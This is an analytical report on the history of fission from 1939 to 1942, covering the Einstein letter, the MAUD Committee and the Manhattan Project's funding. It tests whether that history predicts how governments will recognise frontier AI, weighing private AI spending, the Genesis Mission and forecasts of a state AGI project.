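# Where the history of fission, 1939 to 1942, misleads about government awareness of AI

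## How governments recognised the atomic bomb, and what is inferred for AI

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, split the uranium nucleus. By the end of 1942 the United States had committed to building a bomb based on that discovery, Britain had a project of its own, and Germany and the Soviet Union had started smaller ones. In each country someone had to tell officials about the idea, someone had to check it, and someone had to decide how much to spend on it during a war.

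People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) often use the history of fission from 1939 to 1942 to forecast how governments will recognise powerful AI. Recognition here means the whole process by which a government comes to act on a new capability. If governments recognised the atomic bomb late, through a handful of experts, in secret and under threat of war, the argument goes, they may recognise powerful AI in the same way. The forecast's reliability depends on what happened in those years, which is more complicated than the usual account, and on how much the two technologies have in common.

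### Fission and frontier models

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two roughly equal pieces when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy. Each fission of uranium also releases new neutrons, usually two, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission causes two more, the *n*th generation contains 2ⁿ fissions, and about eighty generations are enough to split all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In practice, some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. A small lump has a large surface for its volume, so it loses too many neutrons for *k* to reach 1. The critical mass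 is the smallest amount of material in which *k* reaches 1 and the chain reaction sustains itself. A bomb can be made by slamming together two pieces that are harmless separately because each is below the critical mass, but are well above it when combined.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Its makers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and tune the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Further training enables it to answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks. It is called general because the same model can do all of these things, unlike a chess program. A model falls behind the frontier when better ones arrive. Private companies build most of these systems, using large numbers of specialised chips, and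 sell access to them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" more narrowly, for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The wider definition is more useful for studying how governments recognise AI, because officials have to find out, among other things, whether a model is dangerous.

### From Berlin to the Manhattan Project

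Hahn published almost immediately. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the physics within weeks, and Niels Bohr took the news to a conference in Washington in late January 1939. The idea of a chain reaction was then very easy to reach. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each arrived at it independently within about a week (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). That spring, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and on 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article, which any official could have read, on the possibility of large fission explosions.

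President Franklin Roosevelt heard in October 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. Albert Einstein had written to him on 2 August, with help from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist who was trying hard to warn someone in power. Einstein called "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable and believed that the German government was backing research on them. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and unofficial adviser to the president, delivered the letter only on 11 October because war had broken out in the meantime, according to the National Archives' *Einstein Letter* (2011). Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US Department of Energy history. He replied to Einstein on 19 October that a board with members from the Bureau of Standards,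 the Army and the Navy would investigate uranium (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). Lyman Briggs, the head of the bureau, chaired the first meeting of this board, the Uranium Committee, two days later.

The committee recommended modest support for separating uranium isotopes, the variants of the element that differ in weight, and for an experiment by Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University. They hoped to start a controlled chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Such a pile might one day drive a ship, but it was far too big for a bomb, and in 1939 Fermi himself thought a bomb unlikely. In June 1940 Roosevelt approved a new National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and science administrator. Bush took over Briggs's committee, barred foreign-born scientists from membership and blocked further publication on uranium.

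A bomb first began to look practical in Britain. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically identical, so separating them depends on a slight difference in mass and is slow and expensive. Early estimates of the critical mass ran to tons. Frisch, by now in Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need, and his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls had a formula for calculating it. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put the critical size at about a pound and the explosion at roughly 1,000 tons of dynamite. They admitted that the figure rested on unconfirmed theory and that they had no information about any such work in Germany. But all the theoretical data had been published, and they could see no effective reply to a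 German bomb except a British one. They therefore urged the government to start at once and to keep their report secret.

Frisch and Peierls's professor, Mark Oliphant, sent their memorandum to Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to convene a group to look into it. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the group because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The group first met on 10 April 1940. It took the name MAUD from Bohr's housekeeper, Maud Ray, whose name in a telegram the British had mistaken for a code.

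The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that its members had started with "more skepticism than belief". They now thought that about 25 lb of uranium-235 would do the damage of 1,800 tons of TNT, that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and that the work deserved the highest priority. In August Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, put the case to the prime minister and warned that it would be unforgivable to let the Germans build a bomb first. The Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* quotes Churchill telling the Chiefs of Staff that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but would not stand in the way of improvement. He authorised a full-scale effort under the code name Tube Alloys.

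In Washington Briggs filed the MAUD report away, but Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had received a draft by another route. On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to pursue research and development as quickly as possible, find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and come back before producing anything. An American review under the physicist Arthur Compton confirmed the main British conclusions on 6 November, a month before Pearl Harbor. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants.

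Germany held a secret meeting on fission the same day the *New York Times* article appeared and immediately began a project in its war office, but its government never made more than a moderate effort. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939, gave it lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and expanded it again from 1943 with considerable help from its spies in the West.

### Awareness, assessment, commitment

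Recognition has three stages. In the first, awareness, responsible officials have heard the claim that the capability exists or is coming. In the second, assessment, someone competent whom the government trusts has checked the claim. In the third, commitment, money, authority or binding rules follow from the assessment. The American and British events fall into these stages as follows.

| Stage | United States | Britain |
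|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Sachs briefs Roosevelt on Einstein's letter, 11 October 1939 | Tizard hears of the possibility, April 1939; Frisch and Peierls's memorandum reaches him, March 1940 |
| Assessment | Uranium Committee, from 21 October 1939; MAUD report arrives in draft, July 1941; Compton's reviews, May to November 1941 | Thomson's first experiments, to February 1940; MAUD Committee, April 1940 to July 1941 |
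| Commitment | Roosevelt's approval, 9 October 1941; Groves's appointment, 17 September 1942; approval of full-scale plants, 28 December 1942 | Churchill authorises Tube Alloys, August 1941 |

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum is classed here as a new claim brought to officials rather than as an assessment. Frisch and Peierls were as competent as anyone to judge a critical mass, but the British government regarded them as enemy aliens and barred them from radar work, and nobody had checked their figure before Thomson.

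This was also Thomson's second assessment. In April 1939 he and the Cambridge physicist William Lawrence Bragg had raised the concern that Germany might seize the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo. The concern reached the defence staff through the master of a Cambridge college and a member of parliament, and the staff asked Tizard for an opinion. Tizard put the odds against success at 100,000 to 1 but had the research continue. By February 1940 Thomson's team had failed to get a chain reaction in natural uranium, and he had decided that the subject was not worth pursuing. Seventeen months later he signed off on the opposite conclusion. His experiments had been a competent test of natural uranium, but they did not show whether a bomb was possible, because the bomb depended on the separated isotope.

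In the American column, it is harder to date the start of commitment. The Uranium Committee obtained its first money, a few thousand dollars, in February 1940, but that paid for investigation and so belongs to assessment. Historians offer at least three dates for commitment itself. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission, place the fundamental decision in the meeting of 9 October 1941, according to the physicist Cameron Reed. Gosling denies that any single decision created the project and thinks the essential pieces were in place by January 1942, when Roosevelt sent Bush a handwritten "OK" on the Compton findings. Ord counts everything before September 1942 as minor commitment and dates major commitment from Groves's appointment and the high priority rating for materials that came with it. The three dates are based on permission, organisation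 and resources respectively. On the definition above, commitment starts on 9 October 1941, because Roosevelt then gave Bush authority to press ahead on the basis of a British finding. Compton's reviewers reported four weeks later, and their two earlier reports, in May and July, had promised Bush nothing usable in the near future.

Whether a government has "recognised AI" depends on which capability is meant. The MAUD Committee remarked in July 1941 that most of the American effort on uranium was going into producing energy rather than a bomb. So the United States had made some progress on one capability and hardly any on another that relied on the same physics. A frontier model has many capabilities at once, and a government could be at the commitment stage for one and unaware of another.

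The claim reached Tizard about three months after fission became public, and Roosevelt about nine months after. Bush's briefing came two days short of two years after Sachs first met Roosevelt. Britain committed within weeks of the MAUD report, but more than two years after Tizard first gave his odds. In both countries, most of the delay fell between hearing the claim and having a check of it that anyone would act on, which fits poorly with the idea that governments were slow because nobody had told them.

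### The inference to AI

The argument from the bomb to AI usually travels as a mood or a comparison in passing. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The discovery is hidden, and few people know of it.
2. Governments therefore learn of it late.
3. A warning from experts, through a direct channel to the top, ends the delay.
4. War, or the threat of war, supplies the urgency.
5. A crash programme run by the state follows.

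If AI followed the same course as fission, some group would build powerful AI out of public view. Officials would not know about it until a scientist or an insider reached a president or prime minister. Fear of a rival power would make that leader listen, and the state would then take over the work.

Each premise has some historical support. Once secrecy began, it was extreme. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) named five people, including Bush, to whom he had limited questions of general policy on the bomb, and Churchill kept Tube Alloys from his own War Cabinet. Sachs, Cherwell and Bush could each get a hearing from their head of government. Einstein, Frisch and Peierls, and Cherwell all gave Germany as the reason to hurry. The Manhattan Project was a very clear example of a crash state programme.

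The dates in the first premise don't quite fit together, though. Hahn published the discovery of fission, and Joliot-Curie's team published the case for a chain reaction. Secrecy came later and covered the work of turning the discovery into a weapon. The inference combines governments that learned late in 1939, when the science was open, with laboratories that were hidden from 1941 onward.

Some of the premises could be true while others are false. The second depends on the first, because if the capability is not hidden, there must be some other reason to expect governments to be late. There may be one, since officials can be slow to respond to something that is in every newspaper. The third premise assumes that the delay comes from ignorance, since a warning cannot fix any other kind. The last two could hold even if the first three are false. For example, a government that had followed AI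 closely for years might still take it over in a war. Each premise also makes one claim about the 1940s and another about AI, and either could be wrong.

### How much similarity a comparison needs

Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, and found 43 works that draw on nuclear cases, strategy or institutions to discuss AI governance. Hatz sorts them by problem: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the first group, which includes Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard and Ord's report, deals with the years this report covers. Interest has shifted over time from the discovery years to later arrangements such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Hatz suspects that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can publish on it.

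Critics of the comparison can point to many differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. Software is hard to detect, companies do much of the work on AI, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity. First, researchers can borrow concepts from the nuclear case. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which states refrain from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. Second, the comparison can provide warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American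 dominance, and an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead might also be rejected. Differences are useful for this purpose, because they can show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would not work for AI. Third, the comparison can make radical ideas easier to discuss. Serious people once proposed that nations put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, so an equally bold proposal for AI chips at least has a precedent.

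This defence is fair, but the sample of 43 is unlikely to include anyone who looked into the history and concluded that it had nothing to offer. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case.

The defence also does not support the five premises. A borrowed concept or a warning can be useful even when the two cases have little in common. But the inference about recognition is a prediction that governments will be late to recognise AI because they were late to recognise the bomb, and it follows only if whatever made them late is present again. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, does not support the premises either. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, calls none of them a perfect analogue, and thinks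 nuclear-style governance might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. But Vermeer's account of nuclear technology begins after the first use of the bomb, when governments already knew about it.

Ord, who does cover the right years, treats the case as a detailed account of another traveller's journey "in a nearby land", not as a map. Ord lists some differences from the atomic case: the world is not on the brink of total war, the new technologies are not weapons, and companies or open academic groups may take the place of competing national programmes. Ord adds that even under identical conditions, a process this complex and dependent on chance might turn out differently.

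The atomic bomb is also a single case, as several of the scholars in Hatz's survey acknowledge. Ord partly answers this objection by noting that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, which makes the episode something of a natural experiment in which five states faced the same discovery. The experiment is weaker evidence about recognition, because the five governments did not learn independently. A British report prompted Roosevelt to act, a Soviet spy passed on a summary of the same report in September 1941, and fear of the German programme drove both the British and the American programmes.

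### The transfer test

Drawing lessons for AI from fission requires a way to decide which parts of the fission story apply. A reasonable rule, called the transfer test here, is that a lesson from fission carries over to AI only if the cause that produced it in 1939 to 1942 is also at work in AI. A resemblance between the two stories is not enough. A lesson that fails the test may still be true of AI for some other reason, but the evidence for it then has to come from AI.

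Frisch and Peierls doubted that anyone would spot a German separation plant, which could be too small to attract attention. They suggested looking at the uranium mines under German control and at German purchases of uranium abroad. The lesson is that a government can learn about a rival's hidden programme by watching its raw material. Uranium was worth watching because nobody can make a bomb of this kind without it, and there were few large known deposits. The MAUD Committee placed by far the largest in Canada and the Belgian Congo.

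The same cause is largely at work in AI. Sastry and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, argue that developers need great numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model and that these chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Vermeer notes that the US Department of Commerce has already put export controls on the chips. So the lesson carries over, with two limits that Hatz also reports from Sastry and colleagues. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. More seriously, once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy without repeating the training, and uranium has no equivalent of that. An official who tracks chips may find out who could train a frontier model and still not know who has a copy of a finished one.

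## Who pays for the research, and so who has to be told

A government could learn about a rival's bomb by watching uranium mines, but it could learn about its own country's work on fission more easily, because the physicists eventually needed its money. Separating isotopes or running large reactors required factories that no university or private investor would pay for, so nobody could build a bomb without first explaining it to officials. AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so they can build a frontier model without government funding. They tell officials about it only by choice or because a law requires it.

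Einstein, Frisch and Peierls wrote the first warnings to governments mainly because they were afraid of Germany, not because they needed money. Frisch and Peierls's calculation cost next to nothing. But physicists could never have built a bomb without telling a government, because they needed its money. Asking for money also forced officials to judge the claim, because they had to approve or refuse the request. Szilard had earlier told a government about chain reactions without asking for money. According to Ord, he transferred a patent application on the idea to the British Navy to keep it secret. The Navy therefore knew about the idea before anyone discovered fission, but had no decision to make about it.

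### Who paid in 1939 and 1940

The first year of American research on the bomb was not state-funded, though the Manhattan Project makes it easy to assume that it was. Ord counts no government commitment in the United States before October 1939, and by then physicists there had done a good deal. In March 1939 Szilard, who had no salaried post, borrowed $2,000 from a friend, the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz, to rent radium for an experiment at Columbia on the neutrons that fission releases. In July he thought of the best layout for a reactor, a lattice of uranium lumps inside graphite. Einstein told Roosevelt in his letter that the experiments were being done within the budgets of university laboratories, and suggested that a go-between look for private donors.

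The Uranium Committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Two months later a private funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, gave $1.15 million, nearly two hundred times as much, towards one instrument at Berkeley. It was a giant cyclotron, a particle accelerator built around a magnet, for the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Lawrence wanted it for nuclear physics in general, though he later used the magnet to develop a way of separating uranium isotopes.

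In Germany the label fits almost from the start, because the war office had its own project from April 1939. Britain reached what Ord calls a moderate commitment in 1940. Private money could fund the American work for a while because it was still cheap. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that takes a lot of money or labour. Universities, foundations and a generous friend could pay for insight, but state funding became unavoidable when the grind began.

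### What the bomb cost

In the three years to late 1942, the American programme spent about $15 million. In the next three it spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Ord also gives a much lower peak of 0.05 per cent, but 0.4 per cent is consistent with the programme's total cost, which was about 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP, with just over half of it spent in 1944. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, about one in five hundred working Americans. Conditions were bad and many left, so around half a million people worked on it in total.

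Only 8 per cent of the money went on research and development, including Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army built its isotope separation plants, took 60 per cent. Szilard could study neutrons on borrowed money, but no friend could have lent him enough to build the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which alone cost about a quarter of the total.

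Historians have thought this generally true of very large projects. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that such sums are available only with "the single-minded devotion of a wealthy state", and then probably only in wartime. They thought worldwide investment in AI might reach that scale over several decades.

### The same scale from private investors

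It took much less time than that, and the money was private. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the whole year. Ord puts the cost of the American bomb programme at about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Even with a generous allowance for inflation since then, the four companies now spend that much in under three weeks.

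Government spending on AI research is far smaller. The best-known American programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, which applies AI to scientific research. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft for the 2027 fiscal year would allow the department at most about $468 million for Genesis work.

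| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb programme, 1939 to late 1942 | $15 million over three years | about 0.004% a year |
| Bomb programme, peak year (1944) | about $0.9 billion | about 0.4% |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.3% |
| Federal agencies' commitments to Genesis | over $5 billion, not all in one year | about 0.016% of one year's GDP |
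| Senate draft for the Energy Department's Genesis work, 2027 | up to $468 million | about 0.0015% |

The shares are based on a GDP of roughly $130 billion a year in the early period and $32 trillion now. The comparison is rough because Amazon's figure includes warehouses, all four companies build data centres abroad, and some of the computing has nothing to do with AI. But even if only a fifth of their spending went on AI in the United States, that fifth would be a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. Genesis is only part of what federal agencies spend on AI, but its budget as a share of GDP is closer to that of the Uranium Committee years than to that of the years under Groves.

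Martin and Halina were right that no state would pay for AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project in peacetime, but they did not foresee that companies would. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

### Who has to be told now

An AI company still has to explain itself to its funders. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts on a call that capital spending for the calendar year would reach about $170 billion, that deliveries of outside capacity were late, and that demand still exceeded supply. Any official can now get this information by listening to the call, whereas in 1943 the equivalent from Groves would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

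Investors care about returns, so they ask how much a company will spend and how fast its cloud business is growing. They have much less reason to ask whether a model still in the laboratory can break into a bank's computers, and a company can answer all their questions without mentioning it. Officials who rely on what companies tell the market will therefore be well informed about the size of the effort but poorly informed about its most worrying results.

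AI research mostly doesn't depend on state money, so the lesson that scientists will have to come to the government doesn't transfer. Officials have no guarantee of hearing about a capability before it exists. When a company does brief them, the briefing doesn't come with a request that they must grant or refuse, so they can listen and do nothing. A law could supply the guarantee. Klyman and Piliero propose that governments consider making companies assess the risks of advanced commercial systems in secure facilities before deploying them, much as they would for research on dangerous pathogens. But a legislature would have to pass such a law, which requires officials who already take the capability seriously, whereas the physicists' need for money forced a decision even from officials who didn't take fission seriously.

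The dependence could return. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, mostly because of AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion in market value in a day after disappointing results. Private investors are still funding AI companies, but if they stopped, some companies might ask the state for loans or guarantees, and officials could demand to see the technology first.

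### What a government learns as customer, regulator, tester and landlord

A government that doesn't pay for the research still deals with AI companies in other ways, and it can learn something from each.

The government is a customer of the AI companies, and under the Genesis Mission it gets much of its AI as a gift. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Scientists at a national laboratory who use a model every day will know quite well what it can do in their field, probably better than an official who only reads reports about it. But they learn only about the model the company supplies, and the company may have a stronger one that it hasn't offered to anyone.

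A government can use regulation to make companies disclose information, including information they would rather keep to themselves, but it has to want to. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump repeated his opposition to regulating AI in a September 2026 interview with *TIME*, saying regulation could put companies out of business. A government that takes this view gives up the one source of information that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

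Testing comes closest to what the MAUD Committee did, because the people checking the claim work for the government. If they get access to a model before its release, they may learn of a dangerous ability in time to act. Without a law, they see only the models that companies choose to show them.

Governments also control much of the land and power that data centres need. Planners and utilities know where a company is building, how much electricity it wants and by when, often years ahead, but they don't know what the company will run on the machines. Much of this knowledge is held locally, in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, which Trump told *TIME* gets $1.5 billion from data centres. A county planning office has no particular reason to share what it knows with anyone who works on national security.

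During the war one organisation, the Army under Groves, did nearly all of this. It paid for the plants, owned the sites, oversaw the contractors and was the only customer for the product, so Groves could get an answer to almost any question he asked. With AI, the scientist using a model, the regulator, the tester and the county planner each know part of what is happening, and nobody will put the parts together unless somebody makes it their job.

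### The forecast of a government project

Many people nevertheless expect the state to take over. The best-known forecast is in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected the core research team, a few hundred people, to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028.

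Aschenbrenner's argument that the government would step in has little to do with a lack of money. He thought companies would find hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and that this would be enough to reach AGI. AGI would then help build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which would decide military competition between states. He thought startups could not protect anything so valuable. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as expecting key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected national security officials to step in once they saw the military stakes and the weak security.

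The idea was not new, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers how the United States could set up and secure such a project, credits the essay with bringing the idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Some on the left want public ownership, for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

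Much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity spread quickly and made countries that had it far stronger than those that didn't, and every arms factory runs on it. Yet governments did not move their electrical engineers to a secret site, and armed forces mostly buy power as other customers do. Computing is a more mixed case, because the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and the Defense Department paid for the network that grew into the internet, but the government left the industries that followed in private hands. It could do so because the military secrets lay in the last few steps of production. A foreign state with plenty of electricity still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints. Martin and Halina also think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with nuclear weapons, since the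 grid began in the private sector, grew piecemeal and was regulated later.

This reply is good if a frontier model is a raw material, to which an army must add its own data, tools and plans to make a weapon. The army can then buy the model on the market and keep its additions secret. The reply is much weaker if the model is dangerous without those additions, for example because it can find a way into an enemy's computer networks. The secret is then in the weights, which a spy can copy, unlike a power grid. Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for nationalisation returned in 2026 after Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. Thierer opposes public ownership in every form, partly because he thinks officials would end up choosing which firms and technical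 approaches deserve support.

### The Genesis Mission, and how the forecast stands

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the executive order that created the Genesis Mission. Its purpose is quite different from that of the Manhattan Project, to which it was immediately compared. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the mission as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Researchers apply for grants to work on a list of national challenges, which has grown from 26 to 33. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 projects at 369 institutions after one year. One collaboration will use AI to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid within 24 hours. Another will apply it to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants.

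None of these is a project to build AGI under government control. Such a project would pay companies to work for it, as the Manhattan Project did, but AI companies and other partners have given Genesis $2.5 billion in computing and access to models, more than five times the ceiling in the Senate draft. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". Groves, by contrast, had the Army's highest priority rating and did not spend the autumn asking appropriators for money. Zhang notes reports that Gil's office is diverting money to Genesis from other research, which Gil disputes.

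Aschenbrenner's other predictions have done better. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article by Stephen Witt that credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing, among other things, that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027. In May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) found most of the essay's technology and infrastructure predictions correct or on course. Its political predictions had not come true. The laboratories had not merged, the government had not set up the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, and export controls had loosened. Dubach calls the verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2027–28 or the end of the decade.

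Trump has since ruled out nationalising the leading AI laboratories, in the *TIME* interview that Stan reports. He was more open to the government owning part of them, as it already owns 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and said "I might. Maybe I could do that". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had reportedly suggested in the summer that each leading AI company give the government 5 per cent of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration deny having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

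Whether a stake would fulfil the forecast depends on how loosely one reads it. Buteau, in *situational awareness is the ai acceleration thesis in one place*, points out that Aschenbrenner did not necessarily mean literal nationalisation. But a government with 5 per cent of several competing companies would be a minor shareholder, entitled to dividends and perhaps some reports, and would not be running a secret laboratory. By December 2026 the United States had no project of the kind Aschenbrenner described, although his dates leave two more years for one to appear.

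A full government takeover by the end of 2028 looks unlikely, partly because Aschenbrenner was right about how much money companies could raise. Companies that can raise more than $700 billion in a year don't have to accept state control to keep building, whereas the physicists did in 1942. His security argument doesn't depend on who pays, and it would be stronger if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights or if a company built something that officials were unwilling to leave in private hands. Officials would have to find out about either event first, and they would not learn of it from the budget.

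## What outsiders can see: secret research and public products

Officials who can't count on learning about research from funding requests have to rely on what outsiders can see. In 1939, they could see much of the work on fission because physicists were still publishing it.

### Fission in the newspapers

The New York Times' *Vast Energy Freed by Uranium Atom* appeared on page 18 on 31 January 1939, weeks after Hahn's experiment. Time's *Great Accident* credited Hahn with "the most violent atomic explosion ever effected by human agency". In March Fermi described the Columbia experiments to American naval and army officers, nearly seven months before Sachs reached Roosevelt. The Navy was more interested in an engine for submarines than in a bomb. At the end of April, the *Times* reported on possible large explosions, which physicists were arguing about in front of journalists at a meeting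 in Washington. Bohr told the meeting that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory cause destruction for miles around a laboratory.

Joliot-Curie's team did the most to inform governments. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, and on 22 April they put the number at three to four per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traces several official programmes to it. Thomson decided to warn the British government. Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the German War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

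The British and German governments first became aware of fission's importance through a scientific journal. If Joliot-Curie had not published his result, both would probably have heard later.

The public record did not make clear what to expect, though. As late as early 1940, a *Scientific American* article on chain reactions had the reassuring title *Don't Worry It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940). An official who followed the subject in the press could have found support for either alarm or indifference.

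### How physicists came to censor themselves

Szilard had wanted secrecy since 1935, when he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He raised the idea again with Fermi in early 1939, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a possibility he considered remote, and Szilard by assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

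By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found for themselves that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication.

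Szilard's group then tried to bring in everyone else. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Joliot-Curie's colleague Hans Halban. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to support the plan. Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

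Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues also had practical reasons, according to Weart. If they waited and others published, they would lose the credit, and perhaps with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to it. They also expected private copies to leak. A bomb seemed many years away to them, which was correct for the only kind anyone had seriously considered yet, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. They cabled their refusal and sent *Nature* the April paper on the same day. The head of the Columbia group then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers came out as well.

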